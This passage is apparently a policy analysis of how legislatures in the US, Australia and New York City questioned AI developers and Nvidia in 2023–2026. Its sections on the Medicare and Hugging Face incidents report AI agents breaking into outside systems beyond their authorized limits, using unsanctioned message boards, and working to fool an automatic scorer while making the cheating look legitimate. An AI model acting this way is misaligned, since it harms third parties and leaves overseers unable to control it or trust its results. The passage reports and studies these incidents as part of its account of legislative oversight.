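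The other explanation is that OpenAI's interests had changed. In 2023 Altman told Ossoff that the company was so short of chips that the less people used its products, the better. In 2025 he opened by saying that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and his written statement promoted Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project. A delayed release would now cost OpenAI far more. The political rewards had changed too. Supporting regulation had pleased a Democratic chair worried about repeating the mistakes of social media, while the new chair had just called industry supporters of regulation foolish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes".

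OpenAI's interests may also have shaped its 2023 position. In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported on documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They showed that in 2022 OpenAI had argued against classifying its general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, as "high risk" under the European Union's draft AI Act. That label would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording that might have applied the label to all such systems. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. OpenAI said that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers and supported the law's aim of making AI safe.

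OpenAI's two views were consistent, since it opposed strict duties on its existing products and supported a licence for more powerful ones to come. But the licence would have placed no burden on the company for some time. At the end of the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal complained that many industries claim to favour rules, "but not those rules". He said he sensed something more genuine in this panel, though the senators hadn't asked Altman which rules OpenAI was opposing elsewhere.

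A simple theory of regulatory capture doesn't fit Altman's 2023 testimony perfectly either. He said that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that regulation shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source projects. A company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for smaller ones to be exempt, although the licence could still have protected the leaders from any newcomer that caught up with them.

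The evidence doesn't clearly distinguish the two explanations, because the change of government altered both the policy debate and what a company could gain by joining it. In September 2026 Altman took a position between the earlier two. He confirmed to Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that the administration had reviewed Astra, OpenAI's new model, under a voluntary process: "But we of course did it." He expected close work with government safety institutes to become more important as models improved. But a company can decline a voluntary review, and because the White House did not plan to publish the framework, outsiders could see little of what the government was checking.

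## Evidence given in private: the Senate's AI Insight Forums and the Australian inquiry

Altman testified in public in both 2023 and 2025, so anyone can see how his position changed. But he also spoke to senators on 13 September 2023, at a meeting with no public transcript. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, had invited him and other technology executives to the first of nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the press and the public.

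In October 2026 an OpenAI executive testified on camera to legislators in Australia, after one of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) got into a government health website. The Australian government withheld much of the other evidence.

### How the forums worked

The forums had 165 guests between September and December 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Schumer ran them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They were not committee hearings, so the committee rules on oaths, minority witnesses and questioning time did not apply. It is also doubtful whether section 1001, the law against false statements, covered what the guests said.

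VentureBeat reported that Schumer thought hearings built around senators' questions would not suit such a complex subject. He wanted experts "talking to one another and answering questions" while senators and their staff "just listen". At the first forum, senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly.

That is a good argument for a long discussion among experts, which five-minute turns rarely allow. It doesn't explain why the public had to stay out, since Schumer could have televised the same discussion. The best reason for closing the doors is that executives may admit more when nobody is filming them. The format also drew more than 60 senators, according to The Washington Times (2023), about twice as many as sit on the largest Senate committee.

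Before the first forum, Schumer promised "top voices in business, civil rights, defense, research, labor, the arts", in remarks that Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum* (2023) reproduced. News organizations named 22 guests:

| Sector | Guests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |
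| Former heads of technology companies | 2 | Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt |
| Trade associations | 2 | Eric Fanning (aerospace) |
| Trade unions | 3 | Liz Shuler (AFL-CIO) |
| Civil rights groups | 2 | Maya Wiley |
| Researchers and critics of the industry | 3 | Rumman Chowdhury, Tristan Harris |

Industry therefore had 14 of the 22 seats if the former executives count, or 64%, against about 15% at congressional hearings in general.

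Critics also attended. Chowdhury worked on AI ethics, although a few days earlier UPI (2023) had cited a report of an apparent lack of speakers from organizations that study it. She or Harris could have corrected Altman, as Marcus had done in May, but the public would know only if someone who was there chose to describe it.

The balance was worse at the forum on national security. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* counted 21 attendees, including two from civil society groups and one from a union. Schumer mentioned China eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then put the first questions to Schmidt, who by then chaired a think tank on technology and national security. Outsiders could see how Schumer framed the subject but had no transcript of Schmidt's answers or of any disagreement with them.

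### Objections to the forums and the 2024 roadmap

VentureBeat reported that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, had criticized the closed format as early as June. Senators from opposite ends of politics also objected. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that executives could lobby senators without having to answer their questions. Josh Hawley, who had questioned Altman in May, refused to attend and asked why Congress was taking private advice from the industry's biggest companies.

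Schumer told reporters afterwards that everyone had agreed the government should play a role in regulating AI. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023), he also reported support for federal help with innovation and for safeguards against problems such as bias.

Agreement on a "role" for government means very little. In May, Altman and IBM's witness had disagreed in public about whether to create a new agency. The chief executives of OpenAI and IBM both attended the forum and could agree with Schumer's sentence without changing position, so his summary left out their disagreement.

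Schumer acknowledged that hearings would still matter alongside the forums, according to Mintz (2023), and in the same week committees held open sessions on a licensing plan, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. Senators could still seek answers on the record in those sessions, though not necessarily from the executives who had attended the forums.

In May 2024 the four organizers published a roadmap for AI policy. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI and mostly left any new rules to Senate committees. A coalition of civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, replied with *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, a report arguing that industry had dominated the forums and that the roadmap offered companies money without giving the public enforceable protections.

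The critics had a fair case about the result, but the closed format made it hard to prove or refute their claim about what caused it. The organizers did not generally attribute recommendations to particular guests. They published the written statements that many guests had submitted, so readers could see what those guests had asked for but not how well they had defended it under questioning.

The $32 billion figure shows how hard it is to trace influence. It came from a 2021 public report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. He was also one of only two people to speak at more than one forum. He may have persuaded the organizers at the forums, or they may have read the report years earlier and invited him because they liked it.

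### How Australia's parliament learned of the Medicare intrusion

The Australian Parliament set up its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence before it knew of any intrusion. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) pointed out in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the idea came from the conservative opposition. The Labor government backed it. The committee's subjects ranged from copyright to national security, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026).

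The intrusion was into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used government emails and text messages to reconstruct most of what followed.

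| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent reaches non-public files on the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 20 August | Parliament sets up the committee |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
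| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies in Sydney |
| 23 November | A minister gives Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and texts |

When Parliament voted for an inquiry into AI, OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least eight days, but the government did not yet know about it. Written submissions were due by 14 September, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI and Services Australia knew what had happened. Academics and campaign groups that met the deadline can't have discussed the most important incident in the inquiry in them.

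### What OpenAI said in public

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to testify. Altman had declined to come, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An Australian summons would have been hard to enforce against someone living in California. Parliament broadcast the session on YouTube, and press accounts mention no closed part.

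An Australian parliamentary hearing is a formal proceeding with a published transcript. The chair of an earlier committee, quoted in *Quote Of The Year* (2020), reminded witnesses that Parliament may treat false or misleading evidence as contempt.

Kwon apologized and called OpenAI's response "not good enough". He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. When asked why nobody had contacted ministers directly, he replied, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

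The first answer explains the delay, and the second explains why OpenAI wrote to a public inbox meant for security tips. But "I think people were thinking" suggests that Kwon was describing a decision other people made. The *Department of Finance's Ministerial Meeting Brief*, written for a meeting with him in September 2025, described him as leading OpenAI's negotiations over partnerships with national governments. He had the authority to apologize and make promises, but the head of the security team would probably have been a better witness on why OpenAI took four weeks to send the email.

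Kwon also agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is strong evidence for calling developers to testify. Once warned, Services Australia could check its own systems to see which files the agent had reached. It could not have found out these facts without OpenAI:

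- what OpenAI had asked the agent to do, and which safeguards it had left off;
- when OpenAI's staff recognized what had happened, and why they waited;
- how many other organizations its agents had affected (it had notified more than 100 worldwide);
- how far back it was searching for similar cases (November 2025).

Even the date of 12 August presumably came from OpenAI. The committee could check the date of the email, because the government had received it, but nobody outside the company could say whether an engineer had spotted the intrusion in July.

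Other witnesses could do little to test these claims. Anthropic appeared by video link the same day, and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the committee that a review of "hundreds of millions of transcripts" had found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. He said that Anthropic would have notified the authorities within days. As a rival, Anthropic had an incentive to draw that contrast with OpenAI, but Orr had no access to OpenAI's records, and nobody at the hearing could check what he said about Anthropic. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organizations' systems.

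Developers gave only a small part of the evidence in the inquiry as a whole. Microsoft and Google executives attended, the recording industry testified about copyright, and the committee expected academics, unions, banks and AI safety organizations during the same week. But most of these witnesses had no first-hand knowledge of the intrusion, so OpenAI was the main source of evidence about it, even though it supplied few of the witnesses.

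Holding a hearing on camera makes evasive answers visible but doesn't force witnesses to give better ones. When Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, invited Kwon to give a 60-second "elevator pitch" for AI, Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. TechRepublic (2024) reported that an Australian Senate committee had already found in 2024 that global technology companies lacked transparency about matters such as their use of Australian training data.

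### What the Australian government kept private

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman about a week before OpenAI notified the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Without a public record of their conversation, the public can't tell whether Altman already knew about the intrusion or mentioned it. This would be much easier to find out if they had spoken at a public hearing, because anyone could look up what members asked and what he answered.

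The government also ran a "rapid review" of the incident. Services Australia, one of the agencies that carried it out, had an obvious interest in how the review described its security. On 10 November Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but the government withheld the reviewers' findings about what had gone wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

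The emails and texts reflected less well on the government than the hearing had. OpenAI's message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the intrusion before they were ready. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, gave Parliament the documents only after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, an article in Dynamic Business, shows that the committee had released its final report by the next day. The committee's members can therefore have made little use of the documents.

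In October the committee sent Albanese a letter with early recommendations. David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had checked and marked up a draft, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026). The news agency AAP saw the markings, which included several suggested changes. The committee's leaders insisted that it was working independently. Nobody has shown that the adviser changed the committee's view of OpenAI, but the government is also an interested party because it was slow to react itself.

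On the day it released the review's recommendations, the government announced a new AI safety regulator, along with plans for independent testing of models and prompt reporting of incidents. Kwon and Orr had both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the announcement did not yet create a duty to report. The hearing can only partly explain these measures, since the government had promised mandatory AI standards and legislation for early 2027 before it knew about the intrusion.

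### When a closed session is worth its cost

The best reason to hear a developer in private is security, because others can exploit an unrepaired weakness if a witness describes it in public. But this reason covers only the technical details, and usually only until someone fixes the weakness. In Sydney, Kwon discussed the delay, the wider search and OpenAI's new monitoring without explaining how to repeat the intrusion.

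Trade secrets are a weaker reason for taking evidence in private, because a committee seldom needs to know how a developer trained a model to judge whether the model is dangerous. It does need test results, though, and a developer may well call those secret. Members who can't assess whether the results are secret would have to take the company's word for it, much as Waxman's subcommittee would have done with R.J. Reynolds in 1994 if nobody had threatened a subpoena.

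The argument that privacy encourages candour is harder to weigh. At a public hearing, a developer is also talking to its investors, customers and possible opponents in court, so it has good reason to admit as little as possible. Privacy makes admissions less risky, but it does the same for false reassurances, because the engineers and former employees who could contradict them never hear them. Closed sessions are therefore better for hearing warnings than reassurances, and members can ask a chief executive to repeat a reassurance in public.

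Schumer's forums offer little evidence that people speak more candidly in private. The points of agreement he announced went little further than what executives had already said in public. Guests may have been franker than his summary suggests, but if so, only the people in the room benefited, and they could not easily use what they had heard to persuade anyone else.

The Australian committee proposed another way to get companies to admit problems. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report recommended barring regulators from penalizing a company based on information it is legally required to disclose about possible unauthorized activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalize the company for what they found. This would reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident without hiding it from Parliament. Some reluctance would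 remain because the company's reputation wouldn't be protected.

The committee also wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, with "employee-like access" to their systems. Such an evaluator could contradict a developer at a closed session, which almost no outside critic could do.

Legislators can also keep a record of evidence they take in private. A committee can question a witness under oath in a closed session, have the session transcribed, and publish the transcript once it is safe to do so. The Insight Forums had none of these protections, and neither do most private meetings with chief executives, such as those Senator Mark Warner held in 2026.

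Australia's Senate already has a suitable test for deciding what to hear in private, though it applies to ministers and officials rather than companies. Under an order recorded by the Parliament of Australia, a minister who withholds information from a committee must specify the harm that disclosure could cause and state whether it would come only from publication or also from telling the committee in private. A developer that had to answer the same questions could probably justify a closed session on the details of an unrepaired weakness, but it would struggle to justify one on when its staff found the intrusion or who decided to wait.

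## Congress in 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the Nvidia hearing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and members of Congress from both parties wrote to Sam Altman. But there is no clear public sign that, by early December, any congressional committee had questioned OpenAI or another frontier developer about the breach at a hearing. The Australian committee questioned an OpenAI executive within a month of the government learning about the Medicare intrusion, which was a smaller incident.

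That month senators questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for more than three hours about chips reaching China, not the risks of a model.

### Letters instead of a hearing

Congress first approached OpenAI in private, when Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, arranged to meet Altman and Huang in late July. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Warner's spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda. If Altman gave Warner any assurances about the breach, other members would have no transcript to hold him to.

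The House subcommittee on cybersecurity had already held a public hearing on frontier models on 4 June, where its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, complained of "nearly no standards, rules, or regulations" (Ramirez, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). After the breach, she and the subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles, asked only for a briefing from OpenAI, saying they wanted to know why it had not identified the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A company can usually give a briefing without taking an oath, creating a public record or facing critics.

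| Date in 2026 | Who wrote to OpenAI | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Ogles (Republican) and Ramirez (Democrat) | A briefing |
| 10 August | Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | Public release of the logs, and answers to 23 questions by 24 August |
| 2 September | Casar | Full answers by 15 September |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley (Republican) | Documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October |
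| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Answers by 24 September, including on restrictions placed on outside investigators |
| 10 September | Senator Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Immediate access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information on its models |

Casar, a Texas Democrat, also tried to get a hearing. He and 18 other Democrats asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule open sessions at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would explain the dangers (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). This division makes sense because the executives could say what had happened and the experts had no product to defend.

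The Democrats had to ask Johnson for a hearing because the majority controls hearings. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he met Altman in June and called it a very good, productive meeting. On that visit, Altman urged Congress to fund the testing of models rather than require approval for them. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Johnson was still talking about a "partnership" with AI companies in mid-September. Johnson could have arranged a public hearing but had first heard the developer's case in private, though he may already have held that view before the meeting.

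Hawley was in a stronger position than Casar to get truthful answers. He chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management and called his inquiry an investigation, so a false answer could be a crime under section 1001. That law probably doesn't cover a reply to a group of minority members. Hawley could also seek a subpoena, but he began with a letter. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

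OpenAI's spokesperson said in response to the senators that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI gave Hawley the answers and documents he had asked for by 1 October.

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) dismissed Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to growing opposition to the industry. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it has an interest in the matter, but little that Congress did that autumn contradicts the article. OpenAI had a good deal of contact with the people writing the law, and Gold and Wu described it as the most supportive company in bipartisan talks on a Senate bill. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the bill would let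 the industry police itself. A developer can therefore help shape a law without testifying about its own failures.

### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, a week after his deadline, and referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and several published reports, which answered many of his questions about the timeline. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says that staff connected it with OpenAI's agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to check whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

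Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters that it had left open. They included:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
- how often in the past year an internal model had exceeded its authorized limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone;
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported;
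- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test;
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident.

Most of these questions concern events that outsiders didn't already know about. OpenAI was fairly open about an attack that its victim had made public, but it would not say how many other times its models had exceeded their limits. Anthropic behaved in much the same way when Rep. Greg Casar sent it similar questions about its own agents' intrusions. His office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) complained that Anthropic, too, had not said how often its internal models had done so.

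OpenAI had a stronger case for withholding the logs. The original letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), called for their public release, and records of a successful attack could help other people repeat it. That risk is a reason to give the logs to a committee in confidence, but it doesn't apply to a count of earlier incidents or the date of a classification decision. A member could have asked for those two facts at a hearing, where any refusal would have been public.

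### The developer's report and the outside report

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report on the breach. The same day, the nonprofits METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Congress could therefore compare OpenAI's account with an outside one, which it could not do when Altman testified in 2023 and 2025.

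OpenAI had asked for the outside analysis and agreed on its terms. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

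| Question | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Which period does it cover? | May to July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Which models were involved? | Mainly an unreleased research model, along with GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for roughly 5% of the activity |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | They thought it might hold solutions and other material for their test | Mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it |
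| What did staff notice beforehand? | Signs of trouble in May, June and early July | Outside the agreed scope |
| Why did the safeguards fail? | OpenAI gives its own explanation | Outside the agreed scope |

According to both reports, the agents were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both reports rely on OpenAI's records. OpenAI also used the outside team's work in its own report, but METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated some of OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser.

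The two accounts differ most on motive. METR and Redwood found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the test's answers, and spent most of their effort making the cheating look legitimate. The accounts do overlap, since some agents looked for solutions at Hugging Face. If the agents only wanted the answers, a developer could hide the answers better, but if they were trying to fool the scorer and tamper with records, committee members have reason to ask how far they can trust the developer's other test scores. The investigators also reported that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, which makes the finding somewhat less alarming.

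Neither report includes the exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini noted the omission from OpenAI's report, and Casar asked for the instructions again in September. The instructions would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from them.

### How independent the outside report was

METR and Redwood were only partly independent of OpenAI. They received no fee, but they worked under an agreement with the company and relied on it for every transcript. OpenAI could redact their text, though METR's opening statement says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the post identifies. METR (2026) also says the investigators changed structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

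The investigators could not run experiments on the main model either. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it. Hawley complained about this in his letter, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Locking away a model that has attacked another company is a reasonable precaution, but it kept them from testing whether the model would do so again.

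Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about these limits in response to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Others replied that it was far better than only the company's version, and that OpenAI had extended a planned two-day visit by inviting the team back twice. Commenters also pointed out that the investigators had too little time to read everything themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts. In one case the AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

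The sceptics are right that OpenAI controlled the questions, but the investigators still published an explanation of the attack that differed from OpenAI's. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, though it contains almost none about how OpenAI managed them.

The most important gap concerns causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for investigations into what motives drive such behaviour and how training and deployment produce them. METR's own team could study the motives but not the training. OpenAI admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by unintended methods, and Axios reported that this may have reinforced some of the behaviour. The admission is believable because it damages the company, but Congress still has only OpenAI's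 word on how large a part training played.

### When OpenAI knew

Hawley mainly accused OpenAI of continuing to test its agents after learning that they were misbehaving. His letter, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), said that OpenAI knew by May that agents were using unsanctioned message boards, and that in early July its leadership approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

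Hawley relied heavily on METR and Redwood's report for the scale of the attack, but their report could not establish when OpenAI knew. The best evidence for his accusation is in the technical report by OpenAI itself:

1. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.
2. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
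3. On 5 July, after a second alert, staff found a serious compromise of an internal system and took that system offline.
4. On 7 July, after adding some protections, OpenAI resumed the tests. The attack on Hugging Face reached its height four to six days later.

OpenAI also wrote that in early July the existence of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although its staff had identified the board on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the staff who knew about the board did not tell those leaders, or if the leaders did not understand what they were told. It is therefore too crude to say only that "OpenAI knew", but the defence that "OpenAI did not know about the breach until 20 July" is too generous, because some of its staff had known about the board for more than three weeks.

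A hearing could settle much of this, but probably not with Altman as the witness, because he could truthfully say that nobody had told him. The committee would learn more from the on-call staff who saw the June alert and from whoever approved the restart, especially if it already had their messages. CyberScoop reported that Hawley asked for internal communications.

### What Nvidia's chief executive told senators

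Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified. He had resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after the White House intervened. The scandal involved his affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for possibly smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. US officials said she had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang said he did not believe she was a spy.

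Congress moved quickly on Nvidia. Huang and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, each answered questions from the leaders of two House committees in the week after Thanksgiving, and Huang appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Both parties wanted answers from Nvidia, as they had from OpenAI, but this time the committee chairs were willing to call in the executives.

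Senators complained that Huang had previously misled them. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told him, "You personally told members of this committee that chip smuggling was not an issue," according to WSOC-TV. Ricketts added that he no longer believed a word Huang said. If Huang gave that assurance in private, anyone else would have found it hard to challenge at the time. But the senators did not rely on him alone. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, held up a letter that he and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had sent Huang a year earlier to warn him of the risks.

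Huang partly apologized, saying he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed export law and had not knowingly sent restricted chips to China, but acknowledged that smugglers had got computers containing its chips into the country. He blamed a long supply chain that ended with "our customers' customers' customer".

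He was more informative about Megaspeed. He said that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments there and "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and that Teter then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. These claims can be checked against inspection records and a dated decision, and the Justice Department was already subpoenaing documents from Nvidia.

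Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia would now require customers to use chip-tracking software. Press accounts mention no independent export-control expert among the witnesses who could have told senators how easily a smuggler might defeat the software.

### Time spent on Huang's private life

AP reports that senators returned to the affair repeatedly, but doesn't say how much time they spent on it. They had good reason to ask about some of it, because a chief executive's relationship with an executive at a large customer is a conflict of interest, and it becomes a security problem if a foreign intelligence service may be involved. Huang admitted that he had told neither Nvidia's board nor the government about the relationship.

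Senators learned less from other exchanges. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, mocked Huang for saying that the relationship had raised "no red flags" for him. This damaged Huang's credibility, which had some value for a committee deciding whether to rely on him, but senators did not learn how many chips had gone missing or when Nvidia's staff first suspected Megaspeed. It also took attention from the hearing's announced subject, how to restrict AI technology while keeping America's lead. Hearings with AI developers could have the same problem, since Altman's dismissal and his disputes with former colleagues would make livelier television than a list of security alerts.

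### What separate questioning achieved

The House committees questioned Huang on 1 December and Teter on 2 December, behind closed doors. Lawmakers then described two conflicts between their accounts. They said Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for export-control compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Teter also said that Alice Huang had asked Huang for a job in government relations for Nvidia in China, and that Huang had told him about the request while travelling there with President Trump. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang hadn't mentioned this the day before.

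On 3 December Huang publicly confirmed to senators that she had asked for a job. He had reportedly left this out of his earlier account, but Teter had disclosed it the day before. This is the clearest gain from questioning the two men separately. If they had sat side by side on 1 December, Teter might have deferred to his chief executive or said nothing about the request.

The conflict over compliance is harder to interpret because the public knows about it only from lawmakers who were already angry with Nvidia. The two accounts may also be partly compatible, since a general counsel can put one customer on a no-sale list without running the compliance department. Even so, the disagreement raised an obvious next question for the committees about who did run the department.

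The Nvidia hearing is also a partial exception to the theory that witnesses with the same interest add little to each other's testimony. In 1994, witnesses from seven rival tobacco companies told the same story, but the two Nvidia colleagues gave differing accounts. Huang and Teter both wanted to protect Nvidia, but neither wanted to be blamed for a compliance failure. Staff at an AI developer could similarly disagree about who restarted a test. Separate questioning works less well if the witnesses can prepare together, or if the second can learn what the first was asked. Lawmakers had spoken to reporters about Huang's answers the evening before Teter's session.

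Huang doesn't seem to have been more candid in private. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the phrases he heard most often in the closed session were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". A criminal investigation was under way, so Huang had reason to be careful whether or not the session was public.

At the end of the public hearing, the Banking Committee approved, without audible objection, a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he failed to appear to testify under oath in a closed session on 17 December. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, was also willing to subpoena members of Nvidia's board, who could say what Huang had told them and when.

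## The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

While members of Congress were writing letters to OpenAI, the New York City Council got four AI developers to answer questions under oath. On 15 September 2026 Julie Menin, the Council's Speaker, wrote to Sam Altman and to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asking their companies to testify on 5 October. She cited the Hugging Face breach and warnings from people inside the industry, according to World Journal's *紐約市議會下月辦AI安全聽證 要求OpenAI、Anthropic代表出席*. She made the session a Committee of the Whole, a rare format that includes all 51 council members.

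### Getting the companies to attend

Meta said in late September that it would take part. Menin said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’*, 2026). Their reluctance looked awkward because Altman and Amodei had both said in September that AI development needed to slow down. Menin argued that if companies could warn about their technology and call for regulation, they could also come to City Hall and answer to New Yorkers (CBS News, *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*).

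SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, did not agree to come. On 28 September Menin and the Council's general counsel issued a subpoena ordering Musk or another representative to testify, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). It was Menin's first use of the Council's subpoena power, as Tissera (2026) noted in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*. SpaceX replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing.

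The Council then told SpaceX that it would ask the state Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court, to enforce the subpoena. SpaceX asked for a meeting and agreed to testify, according to ABC Color's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo de Nueva York* (2026). Its witness appeared before the Council's technology committee on 16 October, 11 days late.

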